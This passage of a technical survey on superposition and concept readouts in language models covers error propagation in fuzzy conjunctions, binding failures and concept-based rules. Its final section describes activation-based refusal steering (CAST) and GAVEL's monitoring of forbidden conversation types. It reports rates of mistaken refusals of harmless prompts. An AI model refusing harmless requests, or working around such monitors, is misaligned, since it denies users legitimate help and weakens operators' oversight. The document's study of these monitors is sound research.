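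A large dictionary also has many chances for a false reading. With a standard deviation of 0.1, an absent concept has a reading above 0.5 about once in 3.5 million cases. A dictionary of 34 million features, the size of the largest that Templeton and colleagues trained, would have about ten such readings on every token. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) therefore distinguishes representing features as a sum of directions, as above, from being able to recover each one with a linear probe.

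The number of dimensions d needed for recovery depends on how strict the guarantee is. In the worst case, k leaks of size 1/√d all have the same sign and add up to k/√d, so d has to grow with k². Vompa (2026) proves in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that far fewer dimensions, on the order of k log m for m features, are enough for recovery to succeed with high probability for a given set of active features.

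### How errors combine in each conjunction

If every reading is within e of its true value, the minimum of n readings is within e of the true minimum, however many readings the rule joins. This is because no reading is lower than the true minimum minus e, and the concept with the lowest true value has a reading of at most the true minimum plus e.

The Łukasiewicz conjunction adds up how far each reading falls below 1, so it also adds up the readings' errors. If all n readings are too low by e, the conjunction is too low by n × e, unless it reaches 0 first. For the product, changing one reading by e changes the result by e times the product of the other readings, so by at most e. Changing all n readings by e can therefore change the product by up to n × e, and the change is close to n × e when the readings are near 1 and e is small.

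For example, suppose that ten concepts each have a true value of 0.95 and that every reading can be off by 0.05.

| Conjunction of ten concepts | Without errors | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded at 0.5 | true | true | true |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Product | 0.60 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |

The Łukasiewicz value can be anything from 0 to 1, even though each reading is nearly right. When the values are lower, the product's absolute error is smaller, but its relative error stays large. If ten readings are each 10% too high, their product is about 2.6 times its true value.

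The thresholded conjunction has no error as long as every reading stays on the same side of the threshold as its true value. If the correct answer is "false", only one absent concept's reading needs to stay below the threshold. But if "San Francisco" is the weakest part and its reading drops from just above the threshold to just below, the answer changes from true to false.

The readings seldom all have their largest errors at once. If two concepts have nearly perpendicular directions, their errors are almost independent, because the active features that leak into both readings lie at unrelated angles to the two directions. In the next table, the true values are 0.7 for "bridge" and 0.6 for "San Francisco", and each reading has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1.

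| Conjunction | Without noise | Average with noise | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Product | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Thresholded at 0.5 | true | true in 82% of cases | |

Independent errors partly cancel in the Łukasiewicz conjunction, so its standard deviation grows with √n rather than n. The product is right on average. The minimum is too low on average, because a reading with a more negative error is more likely to be the smallest. For ten concepts, each with a true value of 0.6, the minimum averages about 0.45. Adding a constant can't correct this bias, because its size depends on the true values. If "bridge" rises to 0.9 in the running example, the bias almost disappears.

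This bias also affects the thresholded conjunction, since the minimum reaches 0.5 exactly when every reading does. For the ten concepts at 0.6, this happens only 18% of the time.

With the same noise and threshold, the thresholded conjunction is almost perfect for concepts whose true value is 0 or 1, because a reading must be off by 0.5, or five standard deviations, to cause a mistake. The 18% error rate in the table occurs only because 0.6 is one standard deviation from the 0.5 threshold.

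### Computing many conjunctions at once

Several mathematical studies use this advantage of yes-or-no features to show how a network could compute with features in superposition. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, require a readout within a small ε of 1 whenever a feature is present and within ε of 0 whenever it is absent. A flat boundary that separates inputs with the feature from those without it is not enough, because if inputs can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary, in some cases no single layer makes "A and B" linearly readable.

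The main problem they study is the universal AND, computing the conjunction of every pair of features when only a few are present at once. A thousand features have 499,500 pairs. With one neuron per pair, each neuron would compute max(0, A + B − 1), the Łukasiewicz conjunction.

Hänni and colleagues instead let the pairs share neurons. Each neuron has a weight of 1 for a small random set of features and a bias of −1, so it outputs 0 unless at least two of its features are present. To read off "bridge and San Francisco", they average the outputs of all neurons connected to both features.

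Suppose there are 100 such neurons, and 5 of them are also connected to "fog". The average then depends on the text as follows.

| Features present | Outputs of the 100 neurons | Average |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | all 0 | 0 |
| San Francisco, fog | 95 at 0, 5 at 1 | 0.05 |
| bridge, San Francisco | all 1 | 1 |
| bridge, San Francisco, fog | 95 at 1, 5 at 2 | 1.05 |

"Fog" causes an error of only 0.05, because few neurons are connected to all three features. Adding neurons can make the error arbitrarily small. The construction still works when the input features are themselves in superposition, but it then needs more neurons.

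Hänni and colleagues also prove that every pairwise conjunction can be read off a sufficiently wide layer with random weights. A probe may therefore detect "bridge and San Francisco" in a network that never uses this conjunction, and they warn against treating a successful probe as strong evidence that the network uses the conjunction.

Their proofs cover only binary features. If "bridge" has the value 0.7, "San Francisco" has 0.6 and "fog" is absent, each of the 100 neurons outputs 0.3. The construction then returns the Łukasiewicz value, but the proofs do not guarantee that errors stay small.

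### Resetting values between layers

When a network computes one conjunction after another, errors accumulate from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues prevent this by placing an error-correction layer after each layer of conjunctions. It rounds each neuron's value to the nearest whole number if that number is less than 1/3 away. A network with layers of d neurons can then imitate a Boolean circuit with many layers and, ignoring logarithmic factors, d^1.5 features per layer.

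Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, use a similar step. If every value that should be 1 is at least 3/4, and every value that should be 0 is at most 1/4, two ReLU layers can restore the exact values. For a value x, they compute

y = max(0, x − 1/4), and then 1 − max(0, 1 − 2y).

The result is 0 for x up to 1/4 and 1 for x from 3/4 upwards, and it rises linearly in between. This step removes all the noise, so the number of layers is unlimited. For a conjunction of many features, Adler and Shavit join the features in pairs, then join the results in pairs, and so on. The network can reset the values after each round, so the errors of ten readings never add up as they do in a single Łukasiewicz or product conjunction.

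The reset destroys graded values, however, because it doubles every distance from 0.5 until the value reaches 0 or 1. "San Francisco" goes from 0.6 to 0.7, then to 0.9, and then to 1. A value of 0.4 goes to 0.3, 0.1 and 0. After a few resets, the network is using Boolean logic with a threshold of 0.5, and noise that moves a value from 0.52 to 0.48 reverses the final result.

Adler and Shavit also prove that for pairwise conjunctions and similar problems, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, although the number they can store may grow exponentially with n. The construction nearly reaches this limit if at most two input features are present. If up to v can be present, it needs about v × 2ᵛ × log m times as many neurons for m features. For v = 20, v × 2ᵛ alone exceeds 20 million, and Templeton and colleagues' SAEs had up to 300 active features on an average token.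 The construction therefore can't realistically describe a language model as it stands, though another might need fewer neurons.

The bias of the conjunction neurons also strongly affects how many features a layer of fixed width can tolerate when it computes conjunctions. According to *The Ball and the Box* (2026), a bias at the midpoint reduces this number from m to the fourth root of m, for example from 100 million to 100. This is likely because absent combinations vastly outnumber present ones, so a stricter threshold prevents many false positives and causes few misses. With a good bias, computing a conjunction directly takes no more capacity than recovering its inputs.

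### What trained toy models do

A network that can implement a construction won't necessarily learn it. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained small networks on the universal AND, typically with 100 input features, 1,000 neurons and exactly 3 features present at a time. The inputs were not in superposition, so the only constraint was the number of neurons. One neuron for each of the 4,950 pairs would have solved the problem perfectly.

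The networks learned a circuit in which every neuron was connected to every input and contributed to every output. Each neuron's weights took only two values, roughly 0.1 and −0.25, in an apparently random pattern, so the neurons fall into four classes for any pair of inputs. With a bias of 0.05 and no other features present, their outputs are as follows.

| Class of neurons | Only bridge present | Only San Francisco present | Both present | Neither present |
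|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both weights 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| B1: 0.1 for bridge, −0.25 for San Francisco | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| B2: −0.25 for bridge, 0.1 for San Francisco | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.05 |
| C: both weights −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Readout: 4 × (A − B1 − B2 + C) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The readout in the last row is exactly "bridge and San Francisco". Other features add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over the many neurons in each class. Newgas estimates that the variance of the remaining error grows with s²/d, where s is the number of features present and d is the number of neurons. When about ten or more features were present, some networks, especially those with few neurons, learned roughly 0.4 × (A + B) instead of this circuit. That formula gives 0.4 when only one of the two concepts is present.

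If "bridge" is 0.7 and "San Francisco" is 0.6 in Newgas's simplified table, class A outputs 0.18 and the others output 0, so the readout is 0.72. This is higher than either input, so no t-norm could produce it. Training on zeros and ones determines the circuit's output for the four combinations of those values, but not for values in between. So even if a language model computes conjunctions correctly for clear cases, we can't infer which fuzzy logic, if any, it uses for unclear ones.

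Other small networks come closer to the theory. One of Adler and Shavit's techniques sends the two inputs of each conjunction to a set of neurons assigned to that conjunction. They report that their later work with Dan Alistarh found this technique in networks trained in the ordinary way.

But researchers can easily mistake other effects for computation in superposition. One much-discussed toy model appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that the model's training targets accidentally mixed the inputs together, and that its advantage disappeared without this mixing.

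*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) then trained a version to minimize the fourth power of the errors rather than the square, which penalizes large errors more heavily. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), describing this network's weights with three numbers gives a loss 1.13 times that of the trained network, while simpler explanations give losses at least 26 times as high.

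The choice of loss also greatly affected the leak in small networks that Borobia and colleagues trained. The leak was between 19 and 32 times the theoretical minimum with the squared loss, and almost exactly at the minimum with a fourth-power loss. Language models use neither loss, so we can't tell from these experiments which case they resemble.

### Digital and analog gates

Engineers have long dealt with the difference between yes-or-no and graded values. In the 1950s, John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable computer from unreliable parts by using several copies of each gate and taking a majority vote. If each copy fails 10% of the time, a perfect vote among 11 independent copies fails about 0.03% of the time. The gates that count the votes can also fail, so the method works only if each gate's failure rate is below a limit, about 9% for one common type of gate.

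*Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks* (Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with analog noise, which shifts a neuron's output by a random amount. Repetition is much less effective against analog noise, because averaging N copies only reduces the standard deviation from σ to σ/√N. With 11 copies, a standard deviation of 0.1 shrinks to 0.03.

They then show that noisy neurons can still compute reliably with a code like the one grid cells use in mammalian brains. Grid cells fire in patterns that repeat at different distances, and together these patterns identify an animal's location. If noise shifts each pattern slightly, there is usually still only one location where they nearly agree. With this code, a network can evaluate any Boolean formula as reliably as required, provided the noise in each neuron is below a certain limit. But the decoder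 has to choose from a fixed list of possible values, so the code protects digital values even though the neurons are analog.

A many-valued logic could use the same method if it allowed only a few truth values, as Giordano and Theseider Dupré's does. The network would round every value to the nearest allowed one after each step. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the allowed values are evenly spaced from 0 to 1.

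| Permitted values | Largest error that rounding removes | Chance of rounding to the wrong value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | less than 1 in 3 million |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.2% |
| 5 | 0.125 | 21% |
| 11 | 0.05 | 62% |

For three or more values, the chances apply to the values between 0 and 1, which can be misread as either higher or lower. At this noise level, a third value such as "partly" might be usable, but a difference of 0.1, such as the one between "bridge" and "San Francisco", would be lost in a single step.

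Borobia and colleagues describe the same limit for linear readouts. When there are more features than dimensions, no linear readout can recover all strengths exactly, but one with a threshold can recover exactly which features are present. Repetition helps less against interference than against the random noise that Zlokapa and colleagues study. Reading the same internal state twice in the same direction gives the same error, so averaging helps only across readings with different errors.

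### Whether language models clean up noise

If a language model computes with features in superposition, it should suppress small errors without suppressing the features. Hänni and colleagues mention weak initial evidence from GPT-2, where small changes to an internal state barely affected the output. But a network could suppress all small changes equally, which would not help it distinguish features from noise.

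Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested for this difference in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They rotated the internal state at an early layer towards a chosen direction and measured how much rotation it took to substantially change the state near the end of the network. They repeated this with mixtures of two directions. If the network distinguishes features from noise, a mixture should need a larger rotation than a pure feature direction, because it is only partly aligned with each feature.

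They summarize the result with an exponent p. Let u and v be the amounts of the two directions in a mixture, in units of the amount that each needs alone. The boundary at which the network responds then follows the curve

uᵖ + vᵖ = 1.

For p = 2, the curve is part of a circle, and the network responds to mixtures as it does to pure directions. For very large p, the curve approaches a square, and the network responds only when one of the two directions reaches its own threshold.

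In the language model Gemma 2 9B, the average p was 2.42 for directions computed from contrasting pairs of sentences, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". It was 2.28 for SAE directions and 2.21 for directions chosen because the model is sensitive to them. For three kinds of control, including random directions, it was between 2.03 and 2.05. The result for contrasting sentences also held in five other models, and p fell towards 2 as the original directions were rotated further.

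The effect is consistent but small. Compared with p = 2, an equal mixture has to be about 6% larger to produce the same response when p = 2.42, and it would have to be 41% larger with independent thresholds. The true effect may be stronger, because the tested directions only approximate the model's own features. In a toy model with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, but it dropped to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the directions were off by about as much as a cosine of 0.8 implies.

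Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also discuss other explanations for the insensitivity to small changes. It could be a general robustness that the model learned for other reasons, or the model might pull unusual internal states back towards familiar ones without using fixed feature directions. In preliminary tests, some directions with a high p did not behave like features in other respects, so a high p is not enough to identify a feature.

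These measurements are consistent with a network that partly suppresses noise, but not with one that resets every feature to exactly 0 or 1. They do not show how the model combines any graded values in a conjunction. An experiment could test this by varying "bridge" and "San Francisco" separately in a model's internal state and measuring how strongly later layers respond to the two together. A response that depends only on the weaker concept would support the minimum, while a sudden jump would support a threshold.

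## Combinations that fail although their parts are detected

A rule that joins "bridge" and "San Francisco" can fail even if a detector correctly detects each concept in every passage. The network may handle each concept alone but not both together. A passage may describe a bridge in Venice and an airport in San Francisco. Or the combination may mean something that its parts do not determine.

Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, use a simple comparison to tell a faulty part from a faulty combination. In their example, an agent follows commands in a small grid world. Its readings of the six basic words are all close to the intended meanings, but it fails on a new combination of them. Combining the agent's own readings by the standard rule would give the right result, so the fault lies in how the agent combines them.

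### Angles that predict failure

In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to predict such failures before anyone tests the combination. In theory, a network can recover sparse features exactly even if their directions overlap, but only if there is no noise. Noise weakens the guarantees more as the directions get closer. Lu and colleagues therefore expect a model to fail more often on concepts whose directions are close together.

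Their measure is called compositional interference (CI). For a combination that involves a set S of directions,

CI = max over i in S of (1/|S|) Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|,

where aᵢ is a direction, the sum runs over all other directions j in S, and |S| is the number of directions. If "bridge" and "San Francisco" have a cosine of 0.2, their CI is 0.1. Suppose we add "USA", with a cosine of 0.5 to "San Francisco" and 0.1 to "bridge". The sums are then 0.3 for "bridge", 0.7 for "San Francisco" and 0.6 for "USA", so the CI is 0.7/3, or about 0.23.

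Lu and colleagues first tested this on SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump twice", which a model must translate into a sequence of actions. They trained small transformers, with internal states of 8 to 64 dimensions, on between 4% and 80% of the possible commands. They always used 100,000 training examples, so only the variety of examples changed. At low coverage, the directions clustered by role, with actions in one group and words such as "twice" in another. At higher coverage, they spread out more evenly, and accuracy rose. The 8-dimensional model translated 17% of the test commands correctly at 4% coverage and 96% at 80%.

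Lu and colleagues next tested language models on two-step questions, such as what year the author of *1984* was born. Its parts are who wrote *1984* and what year George Orwell was born. They kept only questions for which the model answered both parts correctly, and computed the CI from its internal states on the two separate parts. Llama 3.2 3B still failed on 78% of the combined questions.

In the third test, the parts were a fact and a language other than English. The model's internal state for an English question, such as one about the capital of Spain, represented the fact. A set of directions computed from ordinary text in the other language represented the language. The test then used the CI to predict, without translating the question, whether the model could recall the fact in that language.

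To score the predictions, Lu and colleagues ranked the examples from highest to lowest CI and computed the area under the precision-recall curve. This is roughly the share of failures among the top-ranked examples, averaged while moving down the list. A random ranking's score equals the overall failure rate, and a perfect ranking scores 1. The table gives some of the results, with the correlation between CI and a correct answer in the last column.

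| Test | Failure rate | Score of the CI ranking | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, 12 dimensions, 4% coverage | 0.30 | 0.46 | −0.28 |
| SCAN, 64 dimensions, 4% coverage | 0.21 | 0.32 | −0.22 |
| SCAN, 8 dimensions, 8% coverage | 0.53 | 0.57 | −0.12 |
| Two-step questions, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.78 | 0.87 | −0.21 |
| Two-step questions, OLMo 7B | 0.79 | 0.84 | −0.15 |
| Two-step questions, Qwen2.5 14B | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.21 |
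| Facts in Dutch, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.22 | 0.42 | −0.29 |
| Facts in Chinese, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.59 | 0.65 | −0.08 |

The ranking beat chance for all ten languages in Llama 3.2 3B and for 19 of 20 language-model pairs in two other models. The exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5 14B. Lu and colleagues suggest that this model, which was trained on a lot of Chinese text, may recall some facts directly in Chinese without combining anything.

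The effect is consistent but weak for single examples. With a correlation of −0.21, CI accounts for about 4% of the variation in whether Llama answers a two-step question correctly. When Lu and colleagues grouped these questions into bins by CI and averaged the accuracy in each bin, the absolute correlation was above 0.85, but averaging removes most of the other differences between questions. CI is therefore useful for choosing which combinations to test first, but much less useful for deciding whether to trust a particular one. It was also less reliable for whole topics. Among 20 topics per language, higher CI went with significantly lower accuracy in only five of the ten languages.

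A language model's internal states cluster by type of prompt and task, and these clusters can dominate the angles, so Lu and colleagues first subtract each cluster's average. The result also depends on this step. Without it, the correlation for Llama's two-step questions was +0.18 instead of −0.21, because the clusters differed in both typical CI and accuracy.

Lu and colleagues tested several other explanations on SCAN. The link between CI and failure generally persisted among commands with the same number of concepts. It was weaker for commands with only two, where many failures were confusions such as jumping three times for "jump twice". In 11 of 13 settings, CI also correlated more strongly with failure than did the concepts' frequency or co-occurrence in the training data. They also trained 75 models on the same data with different random seeds. On average, a model's own CI ranking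 predicted its failures better than about 41 of the other 74 models' rankings did, compared with 37 expected by chance. This difference is statistically significant but small, so most of what CI measures seems to be common to models trained on the same data. None of these tests changed an angle to see whether the failures changed too, so they do not establish that the overlap causes the failures.

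A different logic would not repair these failures, because they occur inside the network, before anyone applies a formula. A program outside the network can combine the parts instead, for example by asking Llama for the author of *1984*, inserting the answer into the second question, and asking again. This would always succeed on the questions in this test, because Llama answers both parts of each correctly.

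A rule engine likewise takes over the combining for "bridge and San Francisco", but it needs accurate readings when both concepts are present. With a cosine of 0.2, true strengths of 0.7 and 0.6 give readings of 0.82 and 0.74. If the two directions are known and no other concept is active, one can solve for both strengths together:

bridge = (0.82 − 0.2 × 0.74) / (1 − 0.2²) = 0.7.

This better detector also amplifies noise. If the internal state contains noise of equal size in every direction, separating two concepts whose directions have cosine c multiplies the noise in each reading by 1/√(1 − c²). This factor is about 1.02 for a cosine of 0.2 and 2.3 for a cosine of 0.9.

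### Which colour belongs to which shape

"Red" and "circle" are both true of an image that contains a red square and a green circle. "Red and circle" is therefore true under every logic considered so far, but the image contains no red circle. In psychology and neuroscience, the binding problem is the problem of keeping track of which properties belong to the same object.

If a single internal state is the sum of the directions for "red", "square", "green" and "circle", an image of a red square and a green circle produces the same sum as an image of a green square and a red circle, so no detector could tell them apart. Networks can avoid this because they compute many internal states for one input. The models in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) represent an image by 256 tokens, so the square and the circle can occupy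 different ones. A detector that pools its readings over the whole image discards the information about which properties occur together. Goldberg and colleagues' evidence for judging whole passages therefore applies to single concepts, and a conjunction built on such judgements can join properties of different objects.

Savietto and colleagues looked for the directions of six colours and 36 colour-shape pairs in three models that take both images and text. They compared three methods. The first trains a probe to detect the concept. The second, the centroid method, averages the internal states for images with the concept and subtracts the overall average. The third takes the probes' directions for all 36 pairs and keeps only the ten dimensions in which they vary most, the number that six colours and six shapes need if they vary independently.

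To test a direction, they replaced the part of each image token that pointed along one concept with an equally large part along another, then asked the model what the image showed. The colour test used 60 photographs and 300 swaps. The test of pairs used artificial images, and a swap succeeded only if the model reported the new object, stopped reporting the old one and still reported a third object correctly. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

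| Test and method | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL2.5 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours: probe | 3.7 | 61.1 | 3.7 |
| Colours: probe, reduced dimensions | 32.2 | 92.0 | 16.3 |
| Colours: centroid | 84.7 | 88.4 | 95.7 |
| Pairs: probe | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Pairs: probe, reduced dimensions | 44.2 | 46.8 | 17.9 |
| Pairs: centroid | 78.1 | 35.9 | 75.3 |

The plain probes almost never worked for pairs, which suggests that a direction can separate training examples without being one the model uses. The centroid method was the best overall, but not for InternVL. The two halves of the table are hard to compare because the criterion for pairs was stricter.

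A successful swap shows that a model responds to a "blue triangle" direction, but not that this direction encodes which colour goes with which shape. Savietto and colleagues found that two pairs have more similar directions if they share a colour or shape than if they share neither, whichever colour or shape it is. This would be expected if a pair's direction were roughly the sum of its colour's direction and its shape's. If it were exactly that sum, and the readings were added up over an image with a red square and a green circle, "red circle" would score as high as "red square".

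The models' mistakes are consistent with this. Savietto and colleagues showed them images of 2 to 40 coloured shapes and asked, for example, whether there was a purple heart. Accuracy was lower when the closest other object was more similar to the target. The correlation, computed over groups of trials, was between −0.90 and −0.97 when the target was present and between −0.69 and −0.88 when it was absent. The number of objects may explain part of this correlation, because images with more objects are also more likely to contain a similar one. When an image contains a purple star and a blue heart but no purple heart, a wrong "yes" is a binding error in the strict sense, since "purple" and "heart" are both present.

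Repairing such errors requires a richer vocabulary. The rule needs "x is a bridge" and "x is in San Francisco", with the same x in both, instead of "there is a bridge" and "San Francisco is mentioned". Any of the candidate logics can then join the two statements, but the detector must be able to identify which object each reading belongs to. Alternatively, a probe could detect the whole phrase "bridge in San Francisco", provided that its training data include texts that mention San Francisco and a bridge located elsewhere. Otherwise, it could learn only that the two concepts occur together.

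### The order of the colours

Order raises a similar problem, because all the candidate conjunctions are commutative. Classical "A and B" is true in the same cases as "B and A", t-norms are commutative by definition, and the probability that two facts are both true does not depend on which one comes first. In ActivationReasoning's flag task, Rail2Country, the rules for France and the Netherlands, as Helff and colleagues print them, are

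blue and white and red implies France,

red and white and blue implies Netherlands.

The two conditions are equivalent. Italy, Hungary and Bulgaria also share their three colours. Repeating a colour adds nothing in classical logic, so Austria's condition, "red and white and red", reduces to "red and white". A train with one blue, one white and one red carriage therefore satisfies the printed rules for five countries: France, the Netherlands, Argentina (blue, white, blue), Austria, and Mongolia (red, blue, red).

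Yet the system usually names the right country. When the text stated the colours, Llama with ActivationReasoning identified 100% of the French trains and 90% of the Dutch ones, and Gemma identified 100% and 95%. Without information about the order of the colours, the system could not do well on both, because it would answer "France" equally often for French and Dutch trains. Both models also scored 100% on Italy, Hungary and Bulgaria.

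The order of the colours must therefore come from somewhere other than the printed conjunctions. Helff and colleagues' formal semantics treats a concept as true or false at each token, which preserves the position of every colour. But a single token seldom names three colours, so a rule has to combine colours from several tokens, and pooling them over the text would lose their order. The program might collect them in sequence, or steering might favour every country whose rule applies, and the language model's output might then depend on the order in the text. The accuracy figures are compatible with both explanations.

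When the colours were stated, the Llama version of the system scored 0% on Austria and 5% on Nigeria, while the Gemma version scored 100% on both. Both versions used the same rules and detected the colours perfectly, so errors that occur in only one of them probably come from steering.

The direct repair is to include the position in each proposition:

carriage 1 is blue and carriage 2 is white and carriage 3 is red implies France.

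The conjunction is still commutative, but rearranging its parts no longer turns France into the Netherlands. Austria's two red carriages also become separate propositions, so neither is redundant. With the eight colour names in the printed rules and three positions, the encoding needs 24 propositions rather than eight. A logic program can instead store the colours in an ordered list. *Learning Differentiable Logic Programs for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2023) uses this method to answer questions such as which colour is second from the left after deleting a gray object. Its rules contain an explicit term for the position.

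Temporal logics could also help here because they have an operator for "later", which can express "blue, and later white, and later red". But they evaluate each proposition at a particular position, so they too need a detector that records where each colour occurs.

### Pet fish

A guppy is a very typical pet fish, but it is not a typical pet or a typical fish. The psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith used this example in 1981 to criticize attempts to combine fuzzy logic with prototype theory, which holds that people classify things by how similar they are to a typical example.

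Suppose a guppy fits "pet" to degree 0.5, "fish" to degree 0.6 and "pet fish" to degree 0.95. Under any t-norm, the conjunction can be at most 0.5, and probabilities have the same limit. With a threshold of 0.7, the guppy would count as a pet fish but as neither a pet nor a fish. A truth-functional logic that let a conjunction exceed its parts could give the guppy 0.95, but it would then have to give 0.95 to every animal with the values 0.5 and 0.6, including those that make poor pet fish.

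Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee replied in 1995 that typicality is different from membership. A guppy kept in a bowl is completely a pet and completely a fish, even if it is untypical of both. Its degrees of membership in "pet", "fish" and "pet fish" are therefore all 1, and every t-norm correctly gives 1 for the conjunction. Degrees of typicality do not have to obey the laws of conjunction.

Kamp and Partee also discuss adjectives whose standard depends on the noun. Hair that people call red would look brownish on a car. One can adjust for this by rescaling the adjective's values to the range found among things of that kind:

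(value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value).

If redness runs from 0 to 0.5 among kinds of hair, hair with a redness of 0.4 is "red for hair" to degree 0.8. A t-norm can then combine this value with "hair". The repair works because "red for hair" is a new proposition, and computing its value requires knowing the range of redness in hair.

The distinction between typicality and membership does not explain every case. In the 1980s, the psychologist James Hampton found that people sometimes accept an item as a member of a combination but not of one of its parts. Some people counted chess among "sports which are games" but not among sports. One can treat such answers as mistakes, which they are under probability theory, or conclude that the phrase has its own meaning.

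Concept activations can behave like judgements of typicality, as with Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge feature, which responded weakly to other landmarks. A text about an orange suspension bridge in the fog might give "Golden Gate Bridge" a value of 0.9, "bridge" 0.7 and "San Francisco" 0.6. The rule "bridge and San Francisco implies Golden Gate Bridge" still holds, because an implication lets the conclusion be truer than the condition. These values conflict only with a rule that *defines* "Golden Gate Bridge" as the conjunction, which limits its value to 0.6.

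If the activations measure typicality, a better detector can repair the conjunction by mapping them to degrees of membership. If the combination has a meaning of its own, it needs its own proposition and a detector trained on labelled examples of it. To find out which repair a combination needs, one could ask people to judge the same examples against each part and against the whole phrase. A guppy should then score high as a pet, as a fish and as a pet fish, while chess would still score higher as a "sport which is a game" than as a sport.

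## Rules that decide when to intervene

A rule's conclusion can also be an action. An operator might want a model to refuse whenever a formula such as "A and (B or C)" is true of a conversation, and to answer normally otherwise. A wrong truth value then directly causes the model to refuse a harmless request or answer one it should have refused.

### A condition vector and a threshold

Steering can make a model refuse, but it affects every prompt equally. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, therefore put a switch in front of it. Their method, conditional activation steering (CAST), replaces the internal state h at certain layers with

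h + f(s) · α · v,

where v is a vector that makes the model refuse, α is its strength, and f(s) is either 1 or 0. The number s measures how closely h lines up with a condition vector c, which represents a type of prompt, such as hate speech. To compute c, Lee and colleagues collected prompts of that type and prompts of other types, averaged the internal states over each prompt's tokens, and took the direction along which these averages varied most.

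The similarity s is the cosine between h and the projection of h onto c. It is the same whether h points along c or in the opposite direction, so a high s need not mean that the condition is present. CAST therefore also specifies whether s must be above or below a threshold. In the model Hermes 2 Pro, for example, a prompt counts as harmful if s at layer 7 is below 0.048. CAST searches over layers, thresholds and directions of comparison for the combination with the best F1 score on the example prompts. It checks the condition once, when the model first processes the prompt, and if the condition holds, adds v at every later token.

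Lee and colleagues tested this on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The table gives refusal rates in per cent for three of their seven models.

| Model | Harmful prompts: no steering / always / conditional | Harmless prompts: no steering / always / conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19 / 98 / 83 | 1 / 92 / 2 |
| Zephyr Beta | 36 / 99 / 88 | 0 / 95 / 7 |
| Danube 3 Chat | 46 / 77 / 70 | 1 / 46 / 2 |

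The condition removes nearly all the unwanted refusals and loses some of the wanted ones.

A rule can join several conditions with "or", each with its own layer and threshold. Reversing the comparison with the threshold gives "not", so the rule "if the prompt is not about health, refuse" turns a general model into a health assistant. Such a rule also made the model refuse types of prompt that were not in the training data. It worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, which are closer in meaning to the other categories. The experiments don't use "and", although De Morgan's law gives it from "or" and "not".

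The settings do not carry over from one model to another. Useful thresholds lay between 0 and 0.1 for Hermes 2 Pro but between 0.4 and 0.6 for harmful prompts in Zephyr. Even within layer 7 of Hermes 2 Pro, a prompt counts as harmful below 0.048 but as hate speech above 0.029. Operators of different models can therefore share the wording of a rule, but each has to refit the thresholds.

### GAVEL

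CAST needs a separate condition vector for every type of prompt. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) instead describes each forbidden type of conversation as a formula over smaller, reusable concepts, which it calls cognitive elements. It lists 23, including instructions to the user ("click"), tasks ("create content"), behaviours ("threaten") and topics ("taxation"). An operator can combine these elements into a new rule without training a new detector.

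To build the detectors, Rozenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write short examples of each element, such as threatening sentences. They then told the monitored model to think about the element while revising each example, and recorded the outputs of its attention layers. A small recurrent network, trained on 300 examples per element, converts these outputs into 23 values between 0 and 1 for each token. Every element has its own threshold. These are four of the nine rules:

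| Category | Condition |
|---|---|
| Phishing | create content and (click or provide something or personal information) |
| Tax scam | threaten and taxation |
| Election propaganda | create content and electoral politics |
| Racism | create content and ethnic or racial identity and (threaten or hate speech) |

When a condition becomes true, the system can stop the model, replace its answer or steer it. Rozenfeld and colleagues tested only whether the conditions were true in the right conversations.

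The dataset contains 150 generated conversations with the forbidden behaviour for each of the nine categories, and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects. The harmless conversations for racism, for example, include questions about the culture and history of ethnic groups. Fifty of the 150 were held out to set the thresholds, together with 20 checked dialogues per element. With Mistral 7B as the monitored model, balanced accuracy averaged 0.96, ranging from 0.92 for tax scams to 1.00 for romance scams. The false positive rate averaged below 1% and was no higher than 2% in any category. A classifier trained directly on the nine categories had a balanced accuracy of 0.92 and a false positive rate of 7%, which rose to 35% for phishing.

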